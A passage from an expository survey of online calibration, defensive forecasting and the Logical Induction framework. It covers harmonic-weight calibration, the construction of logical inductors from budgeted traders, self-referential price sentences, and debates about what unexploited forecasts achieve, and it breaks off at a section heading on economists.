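Sharp calibration is similarly demanding because the errors must balance separately for each forecast value. The classical methods predict on a grid and, with d outcomes, need about (1/ε)^d rounds to reduce the average error to ε. Hazan and Kakade left open how many rounds a randomized forecaster needs.

Peng (2025), in *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time*, showed that for any fixed ε, a number of rounds polynomial in d is enough for calibration. Each day, Peng's forecaster randomly chooses one of many windows of different lengths and announces the frequencies of past outcomes within it. Each day's forecast takes only about d log(1/ε) computation.

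If the outcomes keep changing within a long window, a forecast based on that window fails, but the shorter stretches inside it must be more predictable than the whole. Peng measures this with entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, which lies between 0 and log d for d outcomes. Entropy therefore cannot keep falling from one window length to the next, so the forecasts from most lengths must be fairly accurate.

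*High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights* (Fishelson and Mohri, 2026) gives a faster and even simpler method. After each round, Forecaster stores a weighted average of all the outcomes so far. The weights are proportional to 1 for the latest outcome, 1/3 for the one before it, then 1/5, 1/7 and so on, and they add up to 1. To make a forecast, Forecaster picks one of the stored averages at random, using the same weights as probabilities.

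Suppose the first three days are sunny, cloudy and rainy. On the fourth day, Forecaster chooses among three stored forecasts:

| Stored after | Sun | Cloud | Rain | Probability of announcing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Day 2 | 25% | 75% | 0% | 22% |
| Day 3 | 13% | 22% | 65% | 65% |

Forecaster doesn't have to solve an equation or know Skeptic's stakes. Fishelson and Mohri's main guarantee weights each forecast by the probability Forecaster announces for it, and Reality may see these probabilities before choosing the outcome. Fishelson and Mohri get the same rates in expectation for the forecasts that Forecaster actually draws.

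The next table compares the number of rounds for ε = 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithms in the exponents.

| Method | Rounds | 10 outcomes | 1,000 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | (1/ε)^d | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| Peng | d^(1/ε²) | 10¹⁰⁰ | 10³⁰⁰ |
| Fishelson and Mohri | d^(1/ε) | 10¹⁰ | 10³⁰ |

The new rate also covers separate yes-or-no forecasts for many events at once, such as rain in each of d cities. Previous methods for that problem needed a number of rounds exponential in d.

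These advances are theoretical, and the bounds are far too large to use. Fishelson and Mohri's rate is best when forecasts and outcomes are points in a ball, where it does not depend on the number of dimensions. Even there, the constants in their proof require roughly 10¹²³ rounds to guarantee an average error of 0.1. The method may do much better on real data than in this worst case, but the theorem does not prove this.

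Some of the computation is unavoidable. Peng proved that any forecaster that must pass all the tests needs at least about d^(log(1/ε)) rounds, so if the error must shrink in proportion to 1/d, the number of rounds grows faster than any fixed power of d. Farina and Perdomo's forecaster needs only about 1/ε² rounds because it has to pass only tests with a bounded norm in the kernel's space. When there are many outcomes, limiting the class of tests therefore reduces computation far more than finding a faster algorithm for all of them.

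### Fixed points that no program can compute

All these methods compute approximations, and with three or more outcomes an exact computation may be impossible. V. P. Orevkov in 1963 and G. Baigger in 1985 showed that a computable continuous function from a square to itself may have no computable fixed point, even though Brouwer's theorem guarantees that one exists. The same is true of a triangle, since we can stretch one shape into the other.

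Skeptic can set the stakes S(p) = φ(p) − p, where φ is a function whose fixed points no program can compute exactly. A forecast p that is safe for every outcome is also safe for every average of outcomes, including φ(p), so S(p)·(φ(p) − p) is at most zero. This product is the squared distance between φ(p) and p, so the two are equal. Every safe forecast against this Skeptic is therefore a fixed point of φ, and no program can compute one exactly.

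A program can always find an approximate fixed point by checking finer and finer grids until φ moves some point by less than a chosen amount. If Forecaster improves the approximation fast enough from round to round, Skeptic's total gain stays as small as we like. So when there are more than two outcomes, a computable forecaster can still defend against any one computable continuous strategy, provided we allow Skeptic this small gain.

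With two outcomes, some safe forecast is always computable, but no single program can find an exact one for every computable S, because it cannot always determine whether a stake is zero or just very small. The price search in logical induction, which involves many prices at once, also finds only approximate prices.

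## Logical induction as defence against polynomial-time traders

A forecaster can limit the winnings of every polynomial-time bettor by defending against a mixture of all their strategies, but doing so takes more than polynomial time. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses such a mixture to assign probabilities to mathematical sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

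Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. In standard logic any statement implies every true statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that this digit is a 7. Anyone who follows the rule must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without having computed it. The statistician I. J. Good wrote about this problem as early as 1950.

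Betting leads to the same difficulty. A forecaster who doesn't know the digit might reasonably price a bet on 7 at 0.1, but anyone who has computed the digit can then make a certain profit. To avoid ever offering a certain profit, the forecaster would have to know every provable fact. The philosophers Ian Hacking and Ellery Eells therefore called for a weaker requirement. Garrabrant and colleagues propose one that allows bettors to profit from facts the forecaster hasn't learned yet, but doesn't allow any polynomial-time bettor to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

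### The criterion

A market here is a program that sets a price from 0 to 1 for every sentence on every day. A ticket on a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and the market buys and sells tickets at its current price.

A program called a deductive process supplies the market with a growing list of proved sentences. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.

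Most sentences are undecided on any given day, so a trader's tickets have no definite value. Garrabrant and colleagues value them separately in every open world. A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. It is open if all the published sentences are true in it and the assignment fits the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". An open world can still contain contradictions that nobody has found. For example, the 87,653rd digit of π may be both even and odd in it until a published proof rules this out.

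A trader is a program that writes an order each day. The order lists sentences and, for each one, a formula for the number of tickets to buy, with negative numbers for sales. The formula can use all prices up to and including today's, but it must be continuous in them. It may combine prices and rational numbers by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two numbers, and dividing by numbers that are at least 1. A polynomial-time trader must write the order for day n in time bounded by a fixed power of n.

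A trader can make money without knowing whether a sentence is true or even what it means. Suppose a ticket on sentence A costs 0.5, while a ticket on "not not A", which means the same thing, costs 0.6. A simple trader sets the size of its trade equal to the price difference, so it buys 0.1 tickets on the cheaper sentence and sells 0.1 on the more expensive one. It pays 0.05 for the tickets on A and collects 0.06 for those on "not not A". The two holdings cancel in every open world, so the trader gains 0.01.

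A trader exploits the market if its worth never falls below some fixed level in any open world, but rises without limit in some of them over time. Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5, a trader buys one ticket a day, and the proof appears on day 10. After nine days, the trader's worth is −4.5 in the open worlds where the sentence is false and 4.5 in those where it is true. From day 10, the worlds where the sentence is false are no longer open, and the trader's worth is 5 and rises by 0.5 a day.

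The definition also covers traders who never collect a payout. Suppose the deductive process proves that at least one of two sentences is true, but never proves which one. A trader who buys ten tickets on each, at prices of 0.2 and 0.3, pays 5 for tickets worth at least 10 in every open world. A trader who can repeat this purchase indefinitely exploits the market.

The gains don't have to appear in every open world. If the price of a sentence sinks towards 0, a trader can buy one ticket at 0.5, another at 0.25, another at 0.125 and so on, without ever spending more than 1 in total. If no proof ever refutes the sentence, there is always an open world in which all these tickets win, so the trader exploits the market even if the sentence is never proved. A market that avoids exploitation must therefore keep the price of an undecidable sentence from tending to 0 or 1.

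A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process.

### Prices, budgets and a trading firm

The construction starts with a single trader whose order the market can read before setting its prices. To find safe prices, the market uses a rule that adds to each price the number of tickets the trader would buy at the current prices, then limits the result to between 0 and 1. By Brouwer's theorem, this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only tickets priced at 1 and sells only tickets priced at 0, so it gains nothing in any world. Foster and Hart's method for several outcomes uses the same rule, except that its prices must add up to 1.

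For example, let a be the price of A and b the price of "not A". One trader knows only that the sentences are opposites and orders 1 − a − b tickets on each. Another thinks A has a probability of 0.8, ignores the second sentence, and orders 0.8 − a tickets on A. Their combined order is

- (1 − a − b) + (0.8 − a) tickets on A
- 1 − a − b tickets on "not A".

Both numbers are zero when a = 0.8 and b = 0.2. The second price reflects what both traders know, and neither could have worked out that price alone.

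The safe prices may be irrational numbers, which the market cannot write down exactly. It therefore tries combinations of rational prices in turn until it finds one at which the trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ on day n, whatever the truth values. The search always ends, because small changes in the prices cause only small changes in the trader's possible gains. The trader's total gain therefore stays below 1.

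Before combining traders, Garrabrant and colleagues give each one a budget, so that one trader's debts cannot offset another's gains. A trader with a budget of b follows its own strategy until its worth falls to −b in some open world, then stops trading for good. Until then, the budget shrinks any order that could lose more than the trader has left. Suppose the budget is 5 and the trader's worth in one open world is −3, which leaves 2. If today's order could lose 4 in that world, the trader places half of it. The reduction is a continuous function of today's prices, so the market can still find safe prices.

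A trader that exploits the market never loses more than some fixed amount, so a large enough budget does not restrict it. The required budget is not known in advance, so the construction runs a copy of each trader for every whole-number budget.

A trading firm then adds up the orders of all these copies. It lists the polynomial-time traders by pairing programs with time limits, and the kth trader joins on day k. The firm divides the orders of that trader's copy with budget b by 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. On any day, only finitely many traders have joined, and all budgets above a certain size have the same effect, so the firm can compute the total.

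The scaled-down copies can lose at most b/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ each, so at most 2 in total. If one copy's worth grew without limit, its scaled-down share would therefore eventually outweigh the other copies' losses, and the firm would exploit the market too.

Each day, the firm writes its combined order as a formula, and the market finds prices at which the order gains almost nothing. The firm's total gain stays below 1, so neither the firm nor any trader on its list exploits the market. The two estimates together also imply that each copy's worth always stays below 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ in every open world. For the tenth trader with a budget of 5, this limit is 98,304.

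### A sentence about its own price

Arithmetic can describe computer programs, including the one that computes the market's prices. Garrabrant and colleagues use Kurt Gödel's method for constructing self-referential sentences to define, for each day n, a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 0.5.

This sentence behaves like Dawid's Reality, so a trader who could buy when the price is below 0.5 and sell otherwise would gain at least 0.5 per ticket.

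The criterion excludes this trader because its order jumps at 0.5. A continuous trader can approximate it by ordering 100 × (0.5 − p) tickets at a price of p, up to one ticket bought or sold.

| Price on day n | The sentence is | Tickets bought | Trader's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | true | 1 | 0.51 |
| 0.499 | true | 0.1 | 0.050 |
| 0.4999 | true | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | false | 0 | 0 |
| 0.501 | false | −0.1 | 0.050 |
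| 0.51 | false | −1 | 0.51 |

If this were the only trader, the market would have to limit the trader's gain on day 10 to 1/1,024, which would require a price within about 0.00002 of 0.5. With steeper traders, the price would have to be even closer to 0.5.

The price cannot be 0.5 every day, because the sentence would then always be false, and a trader who sold one ticket a day would gain 0.5 on each. If the price were always slightly below 0.5, the sentence would always be true, and a trader who bought one ticket a day would gain slightly more than 0.5 on each. The prices of a logical inductor therefore approach 0.5 in a way that prevents any polynomial-time trader from profiting by guessing which side of 0.5 they will be on.

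The same happens with other thresholds. If each sentence is true exactly when its price is below 0.8, the prices tend to 0.8. The proportion of true sentences so far also keeps coming back to around 80 percent, though Garrabrant and colleagues do not prove that it settles there.

This difficulty affects only the price on day n. Afterwards, anyone can compute that day's price and see whether it was below the threshold, so the price of the sentence eventually goes to 0 or 1.

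Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity much as Vovk and Shafer do, as a limit on how precisely a trader can read prices. They have a stronger reason to worry about self-reference, however, because a market that prices every sentence of arithmetic must price sentences about itself, whereas a weather forecaster can often assume that the forecast does not affect the rain.

### What changes from defensive forecasting

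Takemura's lemma applies to the daily price search in logical induction. If a day's order involves k sentences, each of the 2ᵏ ways of marking them true or false is a possible outcome, and a forecast gives each outcome a probability. The price of a sentence is the total probability of the outcomes in which it is true. At these prices the order's average gain under the forecast is zero, and its gain on each outcome varies continuously with the forecast, so the lemma guarantees a forecast at which no outcome gives the trader a profit.

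Garrabrant and colleagues search for the k prices directly. For 20 sentences, this means finding 20 numbers instead of more than a million probabilities. However, the prices may be inconsistent with each other. The market might price both A and "not A" at 0.6, although their probabilities must add up to 1, and it corrects such mistakes only because some trader on the list profits from them. If a list of sentence pairs can be generated efficiently and exactly one sentence in each pair is true, the sum of the two prices for the nth pair on day n approaches 1 as n grows.

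The second difference is that bets in the forecasting game pay off at the end of the round, while a ticket on a mathematical sentence may stay open for years or forever. As a result, traders correct prices much more slowly.

Suppose a program can quickly write down a list of theorems, but the proof of the nth one appears only on day 2ⁿ. If the market keeps pricing the nth theorem at 0.9 on day n, a trader can gain 0.1 on each ticket. If the trader can afford only one open ticket at a time, its purchases go as follows:

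| Day of purchase | Day of proof | Gain from settled tickets before the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.2 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 0.3 |
| 65,536 | 2⁶⁵'⁵³⁶ | 0.4 |

The fifth ticket pays on a day whose number has nearly 20,000 digits. The trader's gains still eventually grow without limit, so a logical inductor has to learn to price the nth theorem near 1 on day n, long before its proof appears. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for every list of theorems that a polynomial-time program can write. But the criterion allows the market to take an extremely long time to learn this.

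Late settlement also makes the budgets more complicated. In a mixture of bettors on rain, each account holds a definite sum after every round, so capping the stake is enough to prevent debt. When a trader bets on mathematical sentences, its holdings have a different value in each open world, so the budget has to prevent debt even in the worst of them.

K29's calibration error has an explicit bound after any number of rounds, whereas the logical induction criterion constrains only the long run. A logical inductor still satisfies the criterion if all its prices are changed on finitely many days. For instance, it could set every price to 0 on day 23, because traders can win only a finite amount on that day.

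The construction does limit each trader's winnings to a definite number, 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ for a copy with budget b, but this does not show how soon any particular price will be accurate. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no program can compute this in general. Suppose a program could give, for every provable sentence and every margin, a day after which the price stays within that margin of 1. We could then find out whether any given sentence is provable by running two searches side by side:

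1. Look for a proof of the sentence.
2. Look for a margin and a day after the program's deadline on which the price is still further than the margin from 1.

If the sentence is provable, the first search succeeds and the second cannot. If it is not provable, its price tends to a limit below 1, so the second search succeeds. Running both searches would therefore decide whether any given sentence is provable, which no program can do for a theory that can describe computer programs.

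### Running time

Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time of their algorithm "underspecified", because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and candidate prices. It is certainly very long, because the firm has to run a growing list of traders with ever higher time limits, and two further steps add more time.

The first is finding the open worlds, which are the combinations of truth values compatible with everything published so far. The firm needs them to apply a budget. Finding them is a version of the satisfiability problem, for which nobody knows a fast general method, and the algorithm tries all the combinations.

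The second is the price search, which would involve 11²⁰ combinations for 20 sentences, or about 670 million trillion, even if prices could only be multiples of 0.1. Checking one combination is comparatively easy, because it only requires considering the case where every sentence turns out in the trader's favour. Better search methods could try fewer combinations, but finding fixed points in many dimensions is hard in general.

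No cleverer algorithm could bring the total down to polynomial time, at least when the deductive process can prove what computer programs output. Suppose some market needed only polynomial time to compute its prices. A trader could then run the market's program before writing its order, much like the bettor who runs the forecaster's program, and proceed as follows:

1. Compute today's price for the sentence that is true exactly when this price is below 0.5.
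2. If the price is below 0.5, order one ticket. Otherwise, sell one.
3. Wait until a published proof has settled the sentence, then repeat with the sentence for a later day.

Each order is for a constant number of tickets, so it is continuous. Each trade gains at least 0.5 once the proof appears, and the proof eventually appears because running the market's program settles the sentence. The trader searches for the proof each day using only as many steps as polynomial time allows, so it may find the proof late. It never has more than one open ticket, which limits its risk to 1, and it trades infinitely often. It therefore exploits the market, so the market was not a logical inductor.

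Unlike the bettor who defeated the rain forecaster, this trader doesn't need Reality's help, because the meaning of the sentence determines the outcome. The trader fails at the first step against an actual logical inductor, however, because computing the price takes too long.

A similar argument applies to other time limits. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) note in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that polynomial time is not crucial to the definition. If traders had only about n² steps, a faster market could satisfy the corresponding criterion. Apart from the small overhead of running its program, the market would still need more time than those traders have. It would also miss any pattern those traders lack the time to find.

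Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They compare it with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which weights every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. No program can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly, but practical methods that combine many predictors and reward the accurate ones use the same basic idea. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest a similar approach that uses a small set of fast traders in a limited field and finds the prices with standard approximation methods. They had not tested whether this works.

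### Where the idea came from

Defensive forecasting preceded logical induction by about twelve years and already used continuous bets, a fixed-point argument for finding safe prices, and mixtures of strategies. These shared methods make it a mathematical precursor, but they don't show that it led to logical induction.

*Logical Induction* cites no work by Vovk, Shafer, Takemura, Foster, Vohra or Kakade. The only work by Levin it cites is a 1970 survey he wrote with Alexander Zvonkin, which it mentions in connection with Solomonoff's theory. It does not cite the 1976 article that contains Levin's lemma.

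Garrabrant and colleagues name other starting points. Their criterion is a weaker form of the coherence requirement in Frank Ramsey's and Bruno de Finetti's arguments, published in 1931 and 1937. They took the idea of combining a huge range of simple experts from Solomonoff, and that of assigning probabilities to logical sentences from the logician Haim Gaifman. For the market, they cite 2012 work by Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock, who used prediction markets as a learning method, and they describe their own results as extending that work to all the sentences of a formal language.

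That market has a direct counterpart in defensive forecasting. Its bettors try to maximize the long-run growth of their money, and its price is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. Defensive forecasting gives the same average for experts scored by logarithmic loss, though the two lines of work do not always cite each other.

Traders who bet on only a few sentences also have a parallel in work on combining experts' predictions. Methods for doing this usually need a prediction from every expert in every round. Alexey Chernov and Vovk let an expert skip a round by repeating the forecaster's own forecast, which leaves the expert's weight unchanged. A trader who orders no tickets on a sentence is in the same position. Garrabrant and colleagues consider this freedom important because it lets a trader correct one small inconsistency without having a view on anything else. Their paper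 does not mention Chernov and Vovk's method, though they may have known of it.

### Variations and later work

The method does not depend on the details of the traders or even on the subject being mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues mention several variations:

- Traders could write simpler formulas, or state a range of trades they would accept at a given price instead of a single number.
- Traders could lose access to the prices and see only random truth values, drawn with the market's probabilities. The requirement would then be that traders almost surely fail to exploit the market.
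- Some sentences could describe observations, such as the pixels of a webcam image. The market would then learn from data and from proofs at the same time.

The market can also incorporate new axioms without restarting. The conditional price of A given B is the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B, capped at 1. Garrabrant and colleagues show that these conditional prices form a logical inductor for the original axioms with B added. A market that began with no axioms of arithmetic could therefore become a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic by conditioning on more of the axioms each day.

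Vanessa Kosoy's *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models* (2017) applies a related approach to sequences of observations. An incomplete model describes only part of how the data arise. For example, it might specify that every second bit repeats the one before it and leave the other bits open. Kosoy's forecaster takes a countable list of such models, and its forecasts come to agree with every one that the true process satisfies. The list need not include a complete description of the process.

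Logical inductors set prices but do not make decisions, even about which sentences to work on. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that faces a series of choices and uses hypotheses to make them. Each hypothesis specifies an option and a predicted reward. The agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose options yield at least the predicted reward. Suppose it must repeatedly choose between a payment of 0.2 and a ticket that pays 1 if some remote digit of π is a 7. If it has no efficient way to predict these digits, it learns to value the ticket at about 0.1 and take the payment.

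## What an unexploited forecaster has and has not achieved

Probability forecasts can be good in three senses. They can be coherent, meaning that no set of bets at the forecaster's prices guarantees the bettor a profit. They can survive a class of bettors, meaning that nobody in that class can get rich betting against them, which is the goal of defensive forecasting. They can also equal the true chances of the events, if such chances exist.

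A forecaster who knows the true chances is coherent and, barring bad luck, unexploited. Being coherent and being unexploited do not imply each other, and neither implies knowing the true chances. Polynomial-time traders cannot exploit logical inductors, even though a logical inductor's prices on a given day may contradict each other, while bettors can exploit many coherent forecasters.

Shafer (2006), in *The Game-Theoretic Framework for Probability*, traces coherence to Pascal, whose fair prices rule out a guaranteed profit. Ville added the principle that nobody gets rich without risking bankruptcy. Checking this principle requires outcomes, not just the prices that are enough to check Pascal's condition.

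### Coherent forecasters can keep losing

The forecaster who said 90 percent every day was coherent, since those prices are correct for a suitably biased coin, but still lost heavily. Learning from the outcomes doesn't always help. Suppose a forecaster is sure that the chance of rain is the same every day, and at first considers 80 and 90 percent equally likely and the only possibilities. The forecaster updates these odds by the rules of probability, so no set of bets guarantees a profit. If wet and dry days alternate, the evidence favours 80 percent and the forecasts soon settle there. A bettor who sells one ticket per unit of capital then gains about 44 percent every two days, for as long as the game lasts.

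The forecaster cannot foresee this from their own model, which gives zero probability to rain on half of the days in the long run. Dawid proved in 1982 that every forecaster who starts from a probability model and updates it in this way is certain that their forecasts will be calibrated. *Randomness is inherently imprecise* (2021) extends the result to forecasters who announce a range of probabilities. They too are almost sure that no bettor will become infinitely rich at their expense.

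Gordon Belot, in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, uses Dawid's result to question whether coherence is enough for rationality. Many statisticians distrust a starting model that fails across a wide range of possibilities. Every forecaster who announces definite probabilities is badly calibrated on topologically typical sequences, so Belot concludes that every starting model deserves the same distrust.

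This argument depends on a sharp test of calibration, and K29 also fails that test on typical sequences. K29's advantage over a coherent forecaster with a bad model is that K29 passes its continuous tests on every sequence.

### Coherence allows any change of mind

Coherence also places few constraints on how forecasts made on different days fit together. The standard rule for updating forecasts is conditioning. Suppose that on Monday morning a forecaster gives a 25 percent chance to each of the four combinations of wet and dry weather on Monday and Tuesday. If Monday turns out dry, conditioning gives Tuesday a 50 percent chance of rain, but on Tuesday morning the forecaster instead gives it 90 percent.

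A bettor who knew that this would happen could profit without risk. On Monday morning, the bettor buys a ticket on "dry Monday, wet Tuesday" for 0.25 and pays for it by selling half a ticket on a dry Monday. If Monday is wet, both tickets are worthless and the bettor breaks even. If Monday is dry, the bettor owes 0.5 but can sell the other ticket for 0.9, a gain of 0.4. The philosopher David Lewis defended conditioning with an argument of this kind, known as a diachronic Dutch book. (A Dutch book is a set of bets that the other side is sure to lose.)

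In *The diachronic Bayesian*, Vovk (2024) objects that this argument assumes the forecaster learns only Monday's weather. A real forecaster also receives overnight data from weather stations around the world. The new price could just as well have been 10 percent, and then the bettor would have lost 0.4. A forecaster may even change a probability without new data, after analysing the old data for longer.

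Vovk proved that this kind of explanation is always available. For any outcomes and any daily forecasts that give every possible outcome some chance, there is a larger probability model in which hidden information arrives each day, the forecasts are the correct conditional probabilities, and this exact record has a positive probability. In the example, the hidden information could be a satellite image that raises the chance of rain to 90 percent half the time and lowers it to 10 percent otherwise.

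In such a model, every bet has an expected gain of zero, so a betting plan that can never lose can never gain either. Forbidding Dutch books over time therefore does not restrict how today's forecast relates to yesterday's.

Avoiding exploitation over many weeks is harder. Suppose the price jumps from 50 to 90 percent after every dry Monday. A bettor who makes the trade above every week, buying one ticket per unit of capital, never risks more than half of their capital and gains 40 percent each time. After twenty dry Mondays, their capital has grown more than 800-fold. A satellite image could explain any one of the jumps, but if rises and falls were equally likely, the chance of twenty rises in a row would be less than one in a million.

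If nobody can beat the original prices, and the forecaster learns nothing else that would help a bettor, then nobody can beat the conditional prices either (Shafer 2008, *Using game-theoretic probability for probability judgment*). This is because a bettor could have arranged any bet at the conditional prices in advance at no net cost, as in the Monday trade. Forecasters always learn more than one fact, so conditioning on one of them involves judging that the others do not matter.

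### Useless forecasts that pass

Forecasts can be uninformative even if no bettor in the chosen class can exploit them. For example, a forecaster who says 100 percent every day never loses money to a bettor who always buys.

Forecasting 0 on the first day and then repeating the previous day's outcome is enough to defend against a pair of bettors who test for errors in both directions. After T days, the average forecast is within 1/T of the frequency of rain. Perdomo and Recht point out that no method can guarantee an error below 1/(2T), so this strategy is close to optimal on this measure. Yet if the days alternate between wet and dry, starting with a wet one, the forecast is wrong every day.

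Forecasts of quantities can be just as uninformative. A forecaster might have to name a river level each day so that the river stays below the named level on 90 percent of days. The forecaster can do this with no information about the river, by naming an impossibly high level on nine days out of ten and an impossibly low one on the tenth.

The Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, detects many useless forecasts of rain. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) uses a standard formula to split it into two parts. The calibration score is the average squared gap between each forecast and the frequency of rain on days with that forecast. The refinement score measures how mixed the outcomes are among days with the same forecast. Lower is better for both. The table gives the scores for an even number of days that alternate between wet and dry.

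| Forecaster | Calibration | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 100% every day | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Repeats yesterday's outcome | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Says 50% every day | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Says 75% on wet days, 25% on dry days | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Says 100% on wet days, 0% on dry days | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an event happens every other day. A forecaster who always says 50 percent is perfectly calibrated, but one who says 75 percent on the days it happens and 25 percent on the other days is more useful, despite being badly calibrated. A forecaster who predicts with certainty that yesterday's outcome will repeat gets the worst possible Brier score but a perfect refinement score, because anyone who noticed the pattern could reverse the forecasts and always be right.

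Foster and Hart argue that refinement reflects expertise. Suppose rain usually lasts exactly two days. A forecaster who has noticed this might give rain a 90 percent chance after one wet day and a 10 percent chance after two. The refinement score for these days is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. For fair coin tosses, the score stays close to 0.25 in the long run, whatever the forecaster does. A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing any such pattern, so Foster and Hart recommend judging experts by the Brier score.

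Experts who know the true chances may also reveal less than they know. Suppose the chance of rain is 20 percent on half of the days and 80 percent on the rest. An expert who reports 30 and 70 percent, and swaps the two reports on a random sixth of the days, is still calibrated. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) shows that when outcomes follow a stable random process, calibration allows such an expert to blend the true chances together and only rules out exaggerating them. Reports of 10 and 90 percent would therefore fail.

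### What richer tests rule out

Most of these useless forecasters fail slightly more demanding tests. Always forecasting 100 percent fails if a bettor who sells tickets is added. Repeating yesterday's outcome fails if bettors can treat days with different forecasts separately, because when rainy and dry days alternate, it rains every time the forecast is 0. The river trick also fails this kind of test, because the level stays below the high forecasts every time instead of 90 percent of the time.

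If wet and dry days alternate, always forecasting 50 percent passes this kind of test, so a bettor has to use other information, such as yesterday's weather. Foster and Vohra show how easily a test can miss a pattern. In their example, two dry days always follow two wet ones, and vice versa. A forecast of 50 percent matches the frequency of rain on all days, on odd-numbered days and on even-numbered days. But a bettor who checks only the days that follow two dry ones finds that it always rains.

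A calibration check can use a rule to choose which days to examine. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved in 2003 that, for any countable list of such rules, a forecaster who randomizes can be calibrated on the days each rule selects, for every sequence of outcomes. The list may include every rule that a computer program can carry out, but then no program could produce the forecasts.

Even this guarantees only that the forecasts will eventually agree with past outcomes. Foster and Vohra contrast it with merging, a stronger property under which the forecasts eventually agree with future outcomes too. Merging would require passing every possible rule, and there are uncountably many.

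How much a forecaster achieves by passing the tests therefore depends on which tests were chosen. Perdomo and Recht make the same point about regret. A forecaster with low regret relative to linear rules predicts well if some linear rule does, but there is no guarantee in advance that one will.

Forecasters can become calibrated without losing what they know about the weather. Foster and Hart's method replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. For example, if it rained on 40 percent of the earlier days with a forecast of 70 percent, the next forecast of 70 percent becomes 40 percent. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the original calibration score, on any sequence of outcomes. If rainy and dry days alternate, the method makes a forecaster who always predicts yesterday's weather correct from the third day on.

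The corrected forecasts may be slightly miscalibrated. Foster and Hart fix this with a second, randomized method, or with a deterministic one if continuous calibration is enough.

### Shafer: valid probabilities without a true model

Researchers agree on the theorem but not on its meaning. Shafer draws the most optimistic conclusion, from three premises:

- Probabilities are valid insofar as they resist statistical tests.
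- Betting can do the work of any statistical test.
- A defensive forecaster can hold off a bettor who combines all the important tests, whatever Reality does.

On this view, a forecaster can give valid probabilities of rain without a true model of the weather. People only have to agree on a repetitive structure, meaning which earlier cases belong with the present one and which data to use. Shafer concludes that getting probabilities right means "describing the past well, not having insight into the future".

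The third premise is the weakest. Shafer calls it a thesis, not a theorem, because "good calibration and resolution" has no precise definition. For any computable forecaster, some computable bettor can exploit it, so in practice someone has to decide which tests are important.

The choice of structure can also determine the forecast. Suppose a governing party has won 60 of its last 100 elections, but only 3 of the 10 held during a recession, and the country is in recession now. A forecaster who ignores the economy might say about 60 percent, and one who includes it about 30 percent. Both may pass the tests for their own structures, and the theorem gives no way to choose between the structures.

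Shafer accepts this limit. When there is no obvious single sequence of earlier cases to use, people have to weigh evidence by other means. In one of Shafer's examples, Joe, a witness who is reliable with a probability of 30 percent, says that Glenn paid for his coffee. Joe's testimony supports "paid" to degree 0.3 and "did not pay" to degree 0. The remaining 0.7 supports neither, because an unreliable witness may still be right.

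Vovk's work on decisions shows how much depends on repetition. Suppose each day's decision leads to a loss between 0 and 1 that depends on the next seven days. Over 10,000 days, there are two possibilities. Either always choosing the best action according to the forecasts loses at most about 1,140 more than the decisions actually made, or a bettor can multiply their money at least a hundredfold against the forecasts. (The decisions must not affect the forecasts or the outcomes.)

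There is no such guarantee if every decision depends on one final event. If that event has a 40 percent chance of happening, the best action each day is to bet against it, but if it happens, all of those decisions turn out wrong.

### Perdomo and Recht: bookkeeping

Perdomo and Recht view defensive forecasting as a form of bookkeeping. The forecaster uses only past errors and today's data. The guarantee holds even if the past has no connection with the future, so it cannot provide any information about the future. To expect past rates to continue is to make a separate assumption, which no statistic of the past can confirm. The outcomes look like random draws from the forecast probabilities only in hindsight and only under the chosen tests.

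In the blog post *Calibrated Games* (Theory of Computing Report, 2026), Recht says that a defensive forecaster can do well in fantasy sports, weather and elections knowing only how the judges will score the forecasts, but warns that "cooking the books isn't the same as clairvoyance". When Recht presented this in class, students looked puzzled, as if they were watching card tricks, which Recht considers the correct reaction.

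Bookkeeping can guarantee a good score only when the score compares the forecaster with a fixed standard, as regret does. Recht notes that no forecaster can guarantee a low Brier score against an opponent who moves last. When the outcome is ordinary weather rather than an opponent's choice, a meteorologist who sees a storm approaching on the charts will get a better Brier score than a forecaster who relies on bookkeeping alone.

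Shafer could also reply that learning from data always involves correcting past errors. Perdomo and Recht themselves show that if the cases are independent draws from one source, correcting past errors this way also gives good forecasts for new cases. The algorithm is the same whether or not the cases are drawn like this, so whether it counts as prediction depends on an assumption about the world.

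### Economists: a defect in the tests

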